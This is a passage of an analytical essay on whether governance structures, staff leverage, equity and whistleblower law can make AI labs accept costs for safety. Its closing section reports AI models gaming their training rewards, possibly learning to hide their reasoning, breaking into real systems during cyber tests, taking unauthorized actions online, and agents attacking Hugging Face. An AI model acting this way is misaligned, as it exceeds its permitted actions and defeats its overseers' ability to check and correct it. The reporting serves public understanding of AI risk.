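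It is also unclear how much the guardians harmed investors. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value, about 6%, in July 2021, but it published disappointing results at about the same time, and a news report that Fried and Reiter cite blames rising commodity prices. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, but the report they cite links his departure to a failed bid for part of the drugmaker GSK and to the arrival of an activist investor.

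The claim that the guardians defeated their own purpose is stronger, since Zinger ended up with more rights than he started with. But Unilever gave him those rights against the directors' wishes. If the directors had controlled the license as well as the brand's integrity, they would probably have got what they wanted. Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their own power. The case therefore supports the usual worry that guardians are too weak at least as well as it supports the worry that they are reckless.

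Fried and Reiter also judge the guardians mainly by what they cost investors. They accept that an arrangement has worked as intended if it costs investors money but advances the mission. Yet they give little weight to what the Ben & Jerry's board achieved in its quiet years, such as saving the factory, and they don't estimate how much of the mission would have survived if Unilever had chosen every director. For an AI lab, the harm to people outside the company could also be far larger than any loss to its investors. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

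*Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, a law student's study of the same company (Van den Hoek, 2025), takes a more favorable view of its guardians. It found that the independent board's right to choose its members had been "surprisingly resilient" and had protected the mission much better than Unilever's contractual promises. Within months, Magnum had emptied the board by changing the rules on who could serve. If the court lets those changes stand, guardians elsewhere will need protection against new eligibility rules as well as dismissal.

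Fried and Reiter also raise a problem that applies more to AI than to ice cream. If guardians at one lab turn down a profitable opportunity, labs without guardians will take it, so even guardians who do their job well may protect the public very little.

### Listed companies with a public purpose

Anthropic is now a listed PBC, but we can learn little from the two dozen or so others about how it will behave under pressure. Most are young, and several, including the online course provider Coursera, the eyewear company Warby Parker and the shoemaker Allbirds, gave their founders extra votes. Allbirds lost more than 90% of its value within a few years of listing, and the indoor farming company AppHarvest went bankrupt in 2023. Both businesses were in trouble, and neither had a well-known fight over its public purpose. Investors don't always object to the PBC form. When the software company Veeva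 asked its stockholders to approve becoming a PBC in 2021, about 99% of the votes cast were in favor.

The French food company Danone is a better test. In June 2020, its shareholders voted by more than 99% to make it an *entreprise à mission*, a French legal status for companies with a social purpose. Less than a year later, after two investment firms had complained about weak returns, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive who had championed the change. Danone kept the legal status. The investors had other complaints about Faber's management, so the case doesn't prove that they punished him for the mission, but the status didn't protect his job.

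Anthropic's outside investors couldn't remove Amodei this way on their own, but they could refuse to buy new shares, which would hurt a frontier lab much more than a yogurt company.

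## Why would safety-minded staff have power over a lab, and when does it fail?

A frontier lab needs researchers as much as it needs capital, and researchers can quit. The labs say that people who joined for safety will insist on it. OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 that a threat to leave can force a board to back down, although they used it to bring back a chief executive. Staff could delay a release the same way if management expected to lose more from their departure than it would gain from an early release. But valuable shares make leaving expensive, and AI systems may soon make researchers easier to replace.

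### How a mission gives staff leverage

A lab with a public mission attracts people who care about that mission. They will work for less money than others, or work harder for the same money. The lab can't easily replace them, because someone who doesn't share the mission would cost more or achieve less. This gives management a reason to listen when they threaten to leave.

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models the part of this argument that concerns pay. In the model, an employer pays a fixed wage, plus a bonus if a project succeeds. The harder the employee works, the more likely the project is to succeed. A motivated employee also values the success itself, most of all when she and her employer share a mission.

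Suppose a success is worth $6 million to a lab, and a researcher who shares its mission values it as much as $2 million in cash. Each $1 million of reward, in money or satisfaction, leads her to work harder and adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. The lab does best by offering her a bonus for success of half the difference between the two values, or $2 million, and she succeeds 40% of the time. For a researcher who cares only about money, the best bonus is $3 million, and she succeeds 30% of the time. After paying the bonus, the lab expects to make $1.6 million from the motivated researcher and $0.9 million from the other.

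If a rival makes both researchers a good enough offer, the lab has to raise both bonuses, but it can still pay the motivated one $2 million less. She can refuse to accept less if the lab abandons its mission. Besley and Ghatak call such a change "mission drift" and warn that it can demotivate staff and make recruiting harder.

Hospitals seem to fit the model. For-profit hospitals use performance bonuses for managers more than nonprofit ones do. As competition increased in the United States, nonprofit hospitals linked their top managers' pay more closely to economic performance. AI labs compete fiercely for researchers, so they too may come to rely more on money and less on the mission.

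In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Hirschman (1970) wrote that people in an organization that is getting worse can leave (exit) or speak up (voice). He argued that loyalty keeps them from leaving at once, and that managers listen to them because they could still leave.

### A dispute at Alder

Alder, the hypothetical lab worth $200 billion, would lose $4 billion by delaying its model for three months. Suppose 100 of its best researchers say they will resign unless it waits, and management believes them. Losing them would set the next model back by almost four months, which at the same rate would cost about $5 billion, or $50 million per researcher. Alder would therefore wait, even if nobody in management cared about safety.

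Changing any one of these numbers can reverse the decision:

| What changes | Researchers who leave | Cost of losing each | Total cost | What Alder does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | $50 million | $5 billion | Waits |
| Fewer of them leave | 60 | $50 million | $3 billion | Releases |
| Alder can replace them twice as fast | 100 | $25 million | $2.5 billion | Releases |
| AI systems can do 40% of their work | 100 | $30 million | $3 billion | Releases |

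The staff can stop the release only if at least 80 of the 100 would resign. Management has to guess how likely each of them is to resign. If it puts the chance at 60%, it expects to lose 60 people and releases the model.

The result also depends on who leaves. Thezvi notes that Anthropic has about $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee. If losing an employee cost Alder only that much, more than 600 people would have to resign before an early release became unprofitable.

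Alder could also offer a six-week delay as a compromise. Suppose this costs $2 billion and satisfies all but 20 of the researchers, whose departure costs another $1 billion. The total of $3 billion is less than the cost of either a full delay or an immediate release. Besley and Ghatak reach a similar result, in which an employer does best by choosing a mission halfway between its own ideal and the employee's. So even staff with power may get only half the testing they asked for.

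### What happens when AI does the research?

In the table, the researchers' threat stops being worth more than the delay once AI systems take over just a fifth of their work. Anthropic says Claude already writes most of the company's code, but researchers also have to decide what to try and judge whether the results mean anything.

AI could even increase the staff's power for a while. If it did 40% of a researcher's work but made the other 60% twice as valuable, losing her would cost Alder $60 million instead of $50 million. A lab might then depend heavily on a few people who direct the AI systems.

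Safety-minded staff would lose their power over a lab if AI systems learned to do the work that still requires people. If Anthropic achieves the recursive self-improvement it is aiming for, its employees will have the least leverage when its models are most dangerous. Anyone relying on staff to restrain a lab should want them to win lasting rules now, while they are still hard to replace.

### How shares make leaving expensive

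Labs pay their staff partly in shares, which normally vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. Someone who resigns usually keeps the vested shares and loses the rest.

Suppose one of Alder's researchers has $10 million of vested shares and $6 million of unvested shares. If a delay lowers Alder's value by $4 billion, or 2%, she loses $320,000. If she resigns, she loses $6 million, unless a new employer makes up for some of it. Her shares give her a modest reason to oppose the delay and a much stronger reason not to resign over the release. She would oppose the delay more strongly if she thought Alder would lose its place among the leading labs because of it, since she would lose $8 million if Alder lost half its value.

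*Taking Voice Seriously*, a later response to Hirschman, argues that leaders respond to unhappy members when leaving is easy or impossible, and respond less when it is possible but difficult. If this political theory also applies to companies, a lab's leaders are less likely to respond to a researcher with a lot of unvested stock, because she can leave but would forfeit that stock.

Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* cites estimates that about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth more than $1 million, and that nearly 600 hold shares worth more than $100 million. The estimates come from a marketplace for private companies' shares, so they are only rough.

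Anthropic employees could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the listing (Dina 2026, *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*). They can sell another 35% after the company publishes its first quarterly results early next year. After that, most will have to set the number of shares, price and date in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days before the sale (Mint, *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*). The co-founders can't sell most of their stock for a year (Gulf News, *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*).

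An employee with $10 million of shares at the offering price could therefore sell $1 million of them on the first day and $3.5 million early next year. With $4.5 million before tax, she could afford to resign over a release. Until then she has reason to watch the share price, which closed 17% above the offering price on the first day and fell below it within a week.

Insiders could sell at most 316 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offering price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. This includes shares held by some outside investors. Selling gives employees more freedom to leave, but it may also lower the share price for those who stay.

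Staff also had some chances to sell before the listing. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of anyone who had worked there for at least two years, up to $2 million per person (The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*). The company was then worth $61.5 billion. It was worth about 24 times that at the listing, though new shares have diluted each holding. Employees who resigned in 2025 gave up unvested shares that would now be worth far more. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026) reports that Anthropic's buybacks and staff sales came to billions of dollars before the listing, but were smaller than OpenAI's.

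Owning shares can also give staff a reason to welcome weaker governance. OpenAI's shares rose from about $430 each in a recent sale to about $483 after the 2025 restructuring. Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) attributes part of this rise to the nonprofit's smaller claim on future profits. An employee whose shares had been worth $1 million gained about $123,000, so anyone on staff who objected to the restructuring was arguing against their own financial interests.

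### Do pledges to charity loosen the tie?

Anthropic encourages its staff to give shares away. Those hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one they give. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, and the company adds one for each.

Suppose an early employee has $10 million of vested shares and pledges half. She keeps $5 million, and her charities will receive $20 million. If the share price then falls 10%, she loses $500,000 instead of $1 million, but her charities lose $2 million. If she values a dollar for those charities at more than 25 cents of her own money, the pledge makes her care more about the share price. For a later hire who pledges a quarter of the same holding, the threshold is 50 cents. People who volunteer to give away that much probably value charity above these thresholds. The pledges make employees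 less self-interested, but many may want growth as much as before.

The early employee also has more reason to stay. If the match covers shares that vest later, resigning with $6 million of unvested shares would cost her $3 million and her charities $12 million.

The kind of charity matters. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports, citing TechCrunch, that much of the money will probably go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each donation. An employee who wants to fund safety research would have to notice that a reckless release increases the risk she is paying to reduce, while one who gives to malaria prevention could more easily conclude that the lab's growth saves lives.

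TechCrunch estimates that employees may have pledged about $23 billion to charity and that Anthropic's match could add $53 billion. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Until then, their charities also depend on the share price. Pledges also bring votes through the Class E shares, so the employees who could help the founders overrule the Trust are largely those whose charities would lose the most if the price fell.

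### Who leaves, who stays and what they know

Researchers who do resign may weaken the colleagues who agree with them. Suppose Alder releases its model and 60 of the 100 worried researchers leave. At the next dispute only 40 remain, and their threat to resign is worth at most $2 billion. Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality would leave first and take their criticism with them. Managers may even be glad to see them go. strategy+business' *Exit strategies* points out that competing firms can end up trading malcontents without improving. A cautious researcher who moves to another lab may strengthen safety there, but she no longer has any say at the lab she left.

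Rapid hiring can have a similar effect. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of its current staff have joined since then. A small lab that pays little attracts mostly people who believe in its mission. Now that nearly every employee may hold more than $1 million of shares, people who care only about money also have a strong reason to apply and to pretend they believe in the mission. Besley and Ghatak assume that employers can tell who is motivated by the mission, but this is much harder in practice.

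Employees who care deeply about safety may still oppose a delay if they think the public is safer with their own lab ahead than with a less careful rival building the most powerful AI first. They may also stay at a lab that worries them, because they would still have to live in a world with its models if they quit. Hirschman thought people in this position could stay too long, because they become convinced that they have to prevent something worse.

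Staff can't object to a decision they don't know about. A lab has good reasons to limit who sees dangerous test results, but this also limits who can complain about them. Anthropic's trading rules may help. A financial adviser to some of its staff told Business Insider that executives can discuss sensitive information more openly with employees if those employees can't sell shares in response to sudden news. Confidentiality terms can also silence people who leave. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and under its paperwork those who refused could lose their vested shares.

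### What do employees care about?

The available evidence is indirect. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the donation match (Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*). That is a high share for a program that involves large donations, but the company's contribution would tempt anyone who already planned to donate. More than 60 current and former employees have promised at least 10% of their income to charity, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. Even if all of them still worked there, they would be only about 1% of the present workforce.

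OpenAI's staff also seem to care about giving, though this is weak evidence that they would resign over a release. They were frustrated when the company took 18 months longer than expected to let them donate shares, and Storyboard18 describes share donation programs as an important tool for recruiting AI researchers.

Anthropic told investors that its mission helps it attract talented people. It also warned that competition, senior departures or rapid growth could divert it from that mission and damage its culture (newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*). The company has an interest in saying that its staff are devoted, but the warning suggests that it doesn't assume they will stay devoted.

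### Employees of incumbents can threaten to leave too

Besley and Ghatak observe that people also choose between ordinary for-profit employers based on mission, and give the cosmetics retailer the Body Shop as an example. Alphabet also employs AI researchers who are hard to replace, and some of them care about safety. Its staff may even find it easier to resign than staff at independent labs, because Alphabet's shares have been publicly traded for years and their value depends much less on any one model.

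An independent lab has two possible advantages. Researchers may trust its mission more if a board of trustees protects it. Besley and Ghatak consider this a good reason to have such a board. The lab also depends almost entirely on its models, so losing 100 researchers would hurt it more than it would hurt Alphabet, which could move engineers over from other divisions and live on advertising revenue while it hired replacements.

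## What have safety-minded employees managed to change?

Employees have won better terms for people who leave, helped change what their companies lobby for, and drawn far more public attention to the dangers of AI. There is no public evidence that they have ever stopped a lab from releasing a model. Most of these changes cost the companies little, while delaying a release by three months could cost billions of dollars.

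### Google and Project Maven

The best-known success came at an incumbent, Google. In 2018 employees learned that the company was helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and never build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published AI principles that ruled out weapons.

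The contract was reportedly worth at most $15 million to Google, in a year when Alphabet's revenue was about $137 billion. The immediate cost was therefore tiny, though Google may have given up larger military contracts later. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Its managers had also become less tolerant of protest, and in 2024 they fired about 50 people over demonstrations against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

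In early 2026, Anthropic rejected the Defense Department's terms for using its models. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement, and hundreds of their employees signed a joint letter in protest, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They wrote that the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". OpenAI's employees had a similar problem in November 2023, when each had to guess whether the others would leave. A letter signed across several companies reduces this guesswork and makes it a little harder for one lab to accept terms another has refused.

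### Leaving to start a rival

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 over disagreements about its direction, then founded Anthropic with several former colleagues. Their departure did not slow OpenAI, which released ChatGPT less than two years later. But Anthropic competed with OpenAI for researchers and customers, which gave its founders a new way to influence their old employer.

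Amodei says that when people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that "almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have said this (Sukheja, in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*). He has an interest in saying so, but his account is plausible because labs compete fiercely for researchers.

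A new competitor also makes everyone hurry. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, an independent organization that evaluates the safety of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. If he is right, Anthropic's founders may have both spread good practices and made the race worse, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

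### OpenAI's exit terms

Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike left OpenAI in the spring of 2024. Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He had wanted OpenAI to take safety more seriously and give his team more computing power, and he left for Anthropic.

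Kokotajlo had more success with a smaller demand. He refused to sign OpenAI's agreement not to criticize the company, although he risked losing vested shares worth about $1.7 million. In May the news site Vox revealed the terms. Within days OpenAI said it would not take anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from the agreements. Kokotajlo kept his shares. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to employees' shares.

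This change appears to have lasted, and several former employees have criticized OpenAI harshly since then. The change was also in the company's interest, because enforcing the terms would have brought in almost no money, and job candidates who had read about them might have gone elsewhere.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter known as "A Right to Warn". The Hill reported that six of them stayed anonymous. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* links the letter to the controversy over the Superalignment team.

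The signatories asked companies to do four things: stop forbidding criticism about risks, support open debate, create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not punish people who went public after everything else had failed. OpenAI had already conceded most of the request about criticism, and California has since written part of the request for anonymous reporting into law. No frontier lab is known to have agreed to the last request, which would matter most to an employee whose managers had listened to her concerns and decided to release the model anyway.

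### The brief against OpenAI's restructuring

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees submitted a brief in Musk's lawsuit, opposing the plan to end the nonprofit's control. They wrote that OpenAI had used its unusual structure to recruit people like them. Their only leverage was what they knew, since they could no longer threaten to resign.

OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan less than four weeks later, but it credited its talks with the two attorneys general for the change. Former staff had also signed an open letter urging those officials to act, so they may have influenced the decision indirectly. They got only part of what they wanted, because OpenAI still removed the cap on investors' profits.

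### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wanted governments to be able to slow AI progress when AI systems do much of the research.

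*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories from that day, which has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. A day later the number had risen to 1,224, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called the letter the most important open letter in years. By then both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

The companies could endorse it easily because the employees had asked them for nothing. Amodei signed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Nobody threatened to resign, whereas in Alder's dispute 100 researchers had leverage because management believed they would leave. The signatures show that many employees are worried, but not how many would give up their jobs and unvested shares over a release.

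The signatories, who include Anthropic's chief executive and more than a thousand insiders, had a reason to address governments. Axios reports that they acknowledged that no single lab can afford to slow down alone. The letter is evidence against the broad claim that an independent lab can afford to put safety first, though a lab may be able to pay for one late release even if it can't afford a long slowdown that its rivals don't join.

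Employees seem to have supplied some of the language their chief executives now use. Korbak and colleagues write that Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed in October, coined the term "pacing". They also write that 394 OpenAI employees signed the letter.

### Resignations from September onward

People had resigned from labs with public warnings before, including safety researchers who left OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week in February 2026 (Barrett 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September attracted far more attention. He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the costly first stage in which a model acquires its basic knowledge. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

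Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that the researcher urged other researchers to "call for different conditions". He thought slowing the AI race might take formal agreements between labs or a temporary ban on some advances.

Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important people still at Anthropic agreed with Coxon in public, which was new. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Anthropic evidently lets senior staff say such things, which many companies would not.

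*Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, and that calls by the labs' chief executives for a slowdown added to it. On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators lasting access to OpenAI, similar to an employee's. Coxon may have hastened that promise, but Altman had already discussed slowing development with the White House in July, and OpenAI was under pressure over the attack on Hugging Face.

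More departures followed. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's Safety Systems team, quit in late September and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous.

Shaya Zarkesh, who had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, explained in November why its staff rarely force it to slow down. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) thinks Anthropic selects for altruistic people, and that their altruism gives them a reason to keep the company ahead of less careful rivals. He was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked letting the company fall behind. Other employees may have seen it differently, but if he is right, hiring more people who care about safety won't necessarily produce more pressure to slow down.

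### Lobbying and political donations

Staff seem to have had more effect on politics than on products. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticized. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. The company backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits.

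An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's policy positions follow from what it sees in its own technology. Curi also reports that executives were adapting to a political backlash and trying to shape rules they considered inevitable. The staff were therefore probably pushing for positions the company already had reasons to take. A source close to the Trump administration thought they had more influence, complaining that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

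### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Korbak had been METR's technical contact when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email; she says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to disconnect it when she asked (Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

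OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns and said it had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It gave no details, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

In their letter, the three fired researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise about outside evaluators, avoid models whose reasoning people can't monitor, and set clear rules for talking to outside experts. OpenAI replied that it was finalizing contracts with evaluators and agreed that the industry needed a commitment on monitoring. OpenAI's leaders stood by the dismissals, though Wang noted that they said they strongly agreed with the letter, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

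Even if OpenAI had good reasons, keeping them secret may make other employees more cautious. A researcher who doesn't know what is prohibited has reason to avoid anything that might be, perhaps including any call to METR.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken that law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Under the law, a catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

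Suppose one of Alder's safety researchers thinks a finished model might cause such a disaster. Whether SB 53 protects her depends on whom she tells:

| Whom she tells | Does SB 53 protect her? |
|---|---|
| Her manager, or a colleague responsible for investigating such risks | Yes |
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | No |
| A journalist or the public | No |

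If Alder fires her after a protected report, she has to show that the report contributed to the decision. Alder then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. This demanding standard is probably the strongest part of the law.

SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Someone like Coxon, who trained models, might not qualify, and contractors don't. Its definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but possibly not one that helps a criminal who directs the attack himself. The law doesn't require Alder to delay anything because an employee is worried.

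Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to directors every quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic had channels before the law required them. OpenAI runs an anonymous hotline for suspected violations of law or company policy. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. A concern that the RSP itself is too weak does not count as a breach.

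Anthropic's listing gave its employees another protection, because federal law forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The law would protect any employee who reported that Anthropic had misled investors about its safety tests, but not one who reported that it had released a model after honestly disclosing the danger.

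No federal law deals specifically with AI whistleblowers. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties proposed one that would protect contractors as well as employees, but Congress has not passed it. A different federal bill could weaken the state rules. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft circulated by Anthropic that would stop states from requiring labs to publish safety plans or report incidents. If companies no longer had those duties under SB 53, employees could no longer report breaches of them.

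### Has anyone stopped a release?

Employees may soon directly test how much power they have over a release. In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models, and that some insiders wanted training to stop entirely. Employees also feared that executives would put profit first (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

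Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither company said its employees had forced a delay. Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from these employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

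Wiblin thinks pressure on the labs has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort behind it, partly because companies fear that their staff will come to see them as the bad guys and leave. That fear could also change decisions before anyone writes a letter. If a researcher finds a flaw and persuades her manager to spend two more weeks on tests, outsiders may never learn of the delay because the company may not have announced a release date. Employees rarely resign over arguments they win, so the public record probably overstates how often they lose.

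The same silence would follow if the manager ignored her and she decided to stay. Documents sometimes settle such questions later. The public learned much of what Sutskever had written about Altman only because Musk sued, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI may reveal more. Starting in 2027, SB 53 also requires the state's attorney general to publish anonymized yearly summaries of whistleblower reports. These may show how often safety staff went to the state, but they won't include employees who persuaded a manager instead.

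## When have these labs accepted a cost for safety, and when have they weakened their promises?

The labs' leaders have held back models, paused training and refused a government's terms, but staff aren't known to have stopped a release. Anthropic probably took the two largest risks for the sake of safety, in 2022 and in February 2026. Most of the other decisions caused delays of a few weeks and followed a security failure that would have worried any company. But both labs have also loosened written promises that might have obliged them to stop.

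Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. How much such a decision proves depends on what the lab gave up, for how long, whether a rival was gaining at the time, and whether the lab had another reason for it.

### Holding back before anything went wrong

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. It said a year later that it had held the model back to avoid speeding up progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and on the same day that OpenAI launched GPT-4.

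Anthropic delayed releasing a chatbot and may have given up the chance to make the first popular one. That could be a larger sacrifice than any either lab has made since. But nobody knew then how popular chatbots would be, and Anthropic had just raised $580 million and had no customers waiting, so the delay seemed to risk little. This is the best example of a lab without older products feeling free to wait. Anthropic released its chatbot a few months after a rival released a similar one.

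In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude without restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously applied publicly only to foreign adversaries, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and told a court that the dispute put billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue at risk, according to the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* (2026).

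The contract was worth about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but the threat to the rest of its business was serious. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to replace it. In March a judge blocked Hegseth's designation and Trump's order, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's speech, but a parallel designation was still in force in June.

The refusal also impressed customers who wanted an AI company they could trust. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in late May, though fast-growing revenue probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic could not have counted on support from the judge or customers when it refused, so the refusal is the best evidence that an independent lab will risk a lot for a principle. But the principle concerned what a customer may do with a model, and Anthropic didn't have to slow work on its next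 model to uphold it.

In April Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model publicly because of cybersecurity concerns, Gizmodo reported. It instead offered Claude Mythos Preview by invitation, eventually to about 200 vetted organizations. On 9 June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards.

Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of general sales. It probably lost less than that suggests, because it was short of computing capacity and no rival seemed to have a model as good. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* also argues that the limited access became a selling point.

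Three days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. The suspension may have been expensive, but we can't use it to judge the company's willingness to wait, because Anthropic was obeying an order.

### Pausing after security failures

Labs train models partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. Engineers call each set of tasks and rules an environment. If an environment has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it to get rewards.

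Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several occasions that year when the company slowed down to deal with alignment and security problems. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and some training runs had accidentally used the model's private reasoning, which might teach a model to hide that reasoning. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.

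These were real costs, but Anthropic also had commercial reasons to accept them. A model that learns to cheat is less useful to customers, and better security protects a very expensive model from theft.

The repairs did not prevent an accident. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A contractor's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of its own tests. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and stopped training those models in its riskier RL environments for several weeks. Most RL training had resumed by the end of August.

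Anthropic found the three July incidents after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look. Anthropic wrote that the two affected organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. It could probably have kept the incidents private, so it deserves some credit for publishing them.

OpenAI had a worse accident in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. It then found evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the highest level of danger in its cybersecurity rules. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned RL run remained on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products continued.

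OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. This expense will continue long after the pause, so it may be the larger sacrifice.

Nolan (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was the second leading lab to reveal that it had paused some training. Both labs slowed down in the same summer, so neither risked falling far behind the other.

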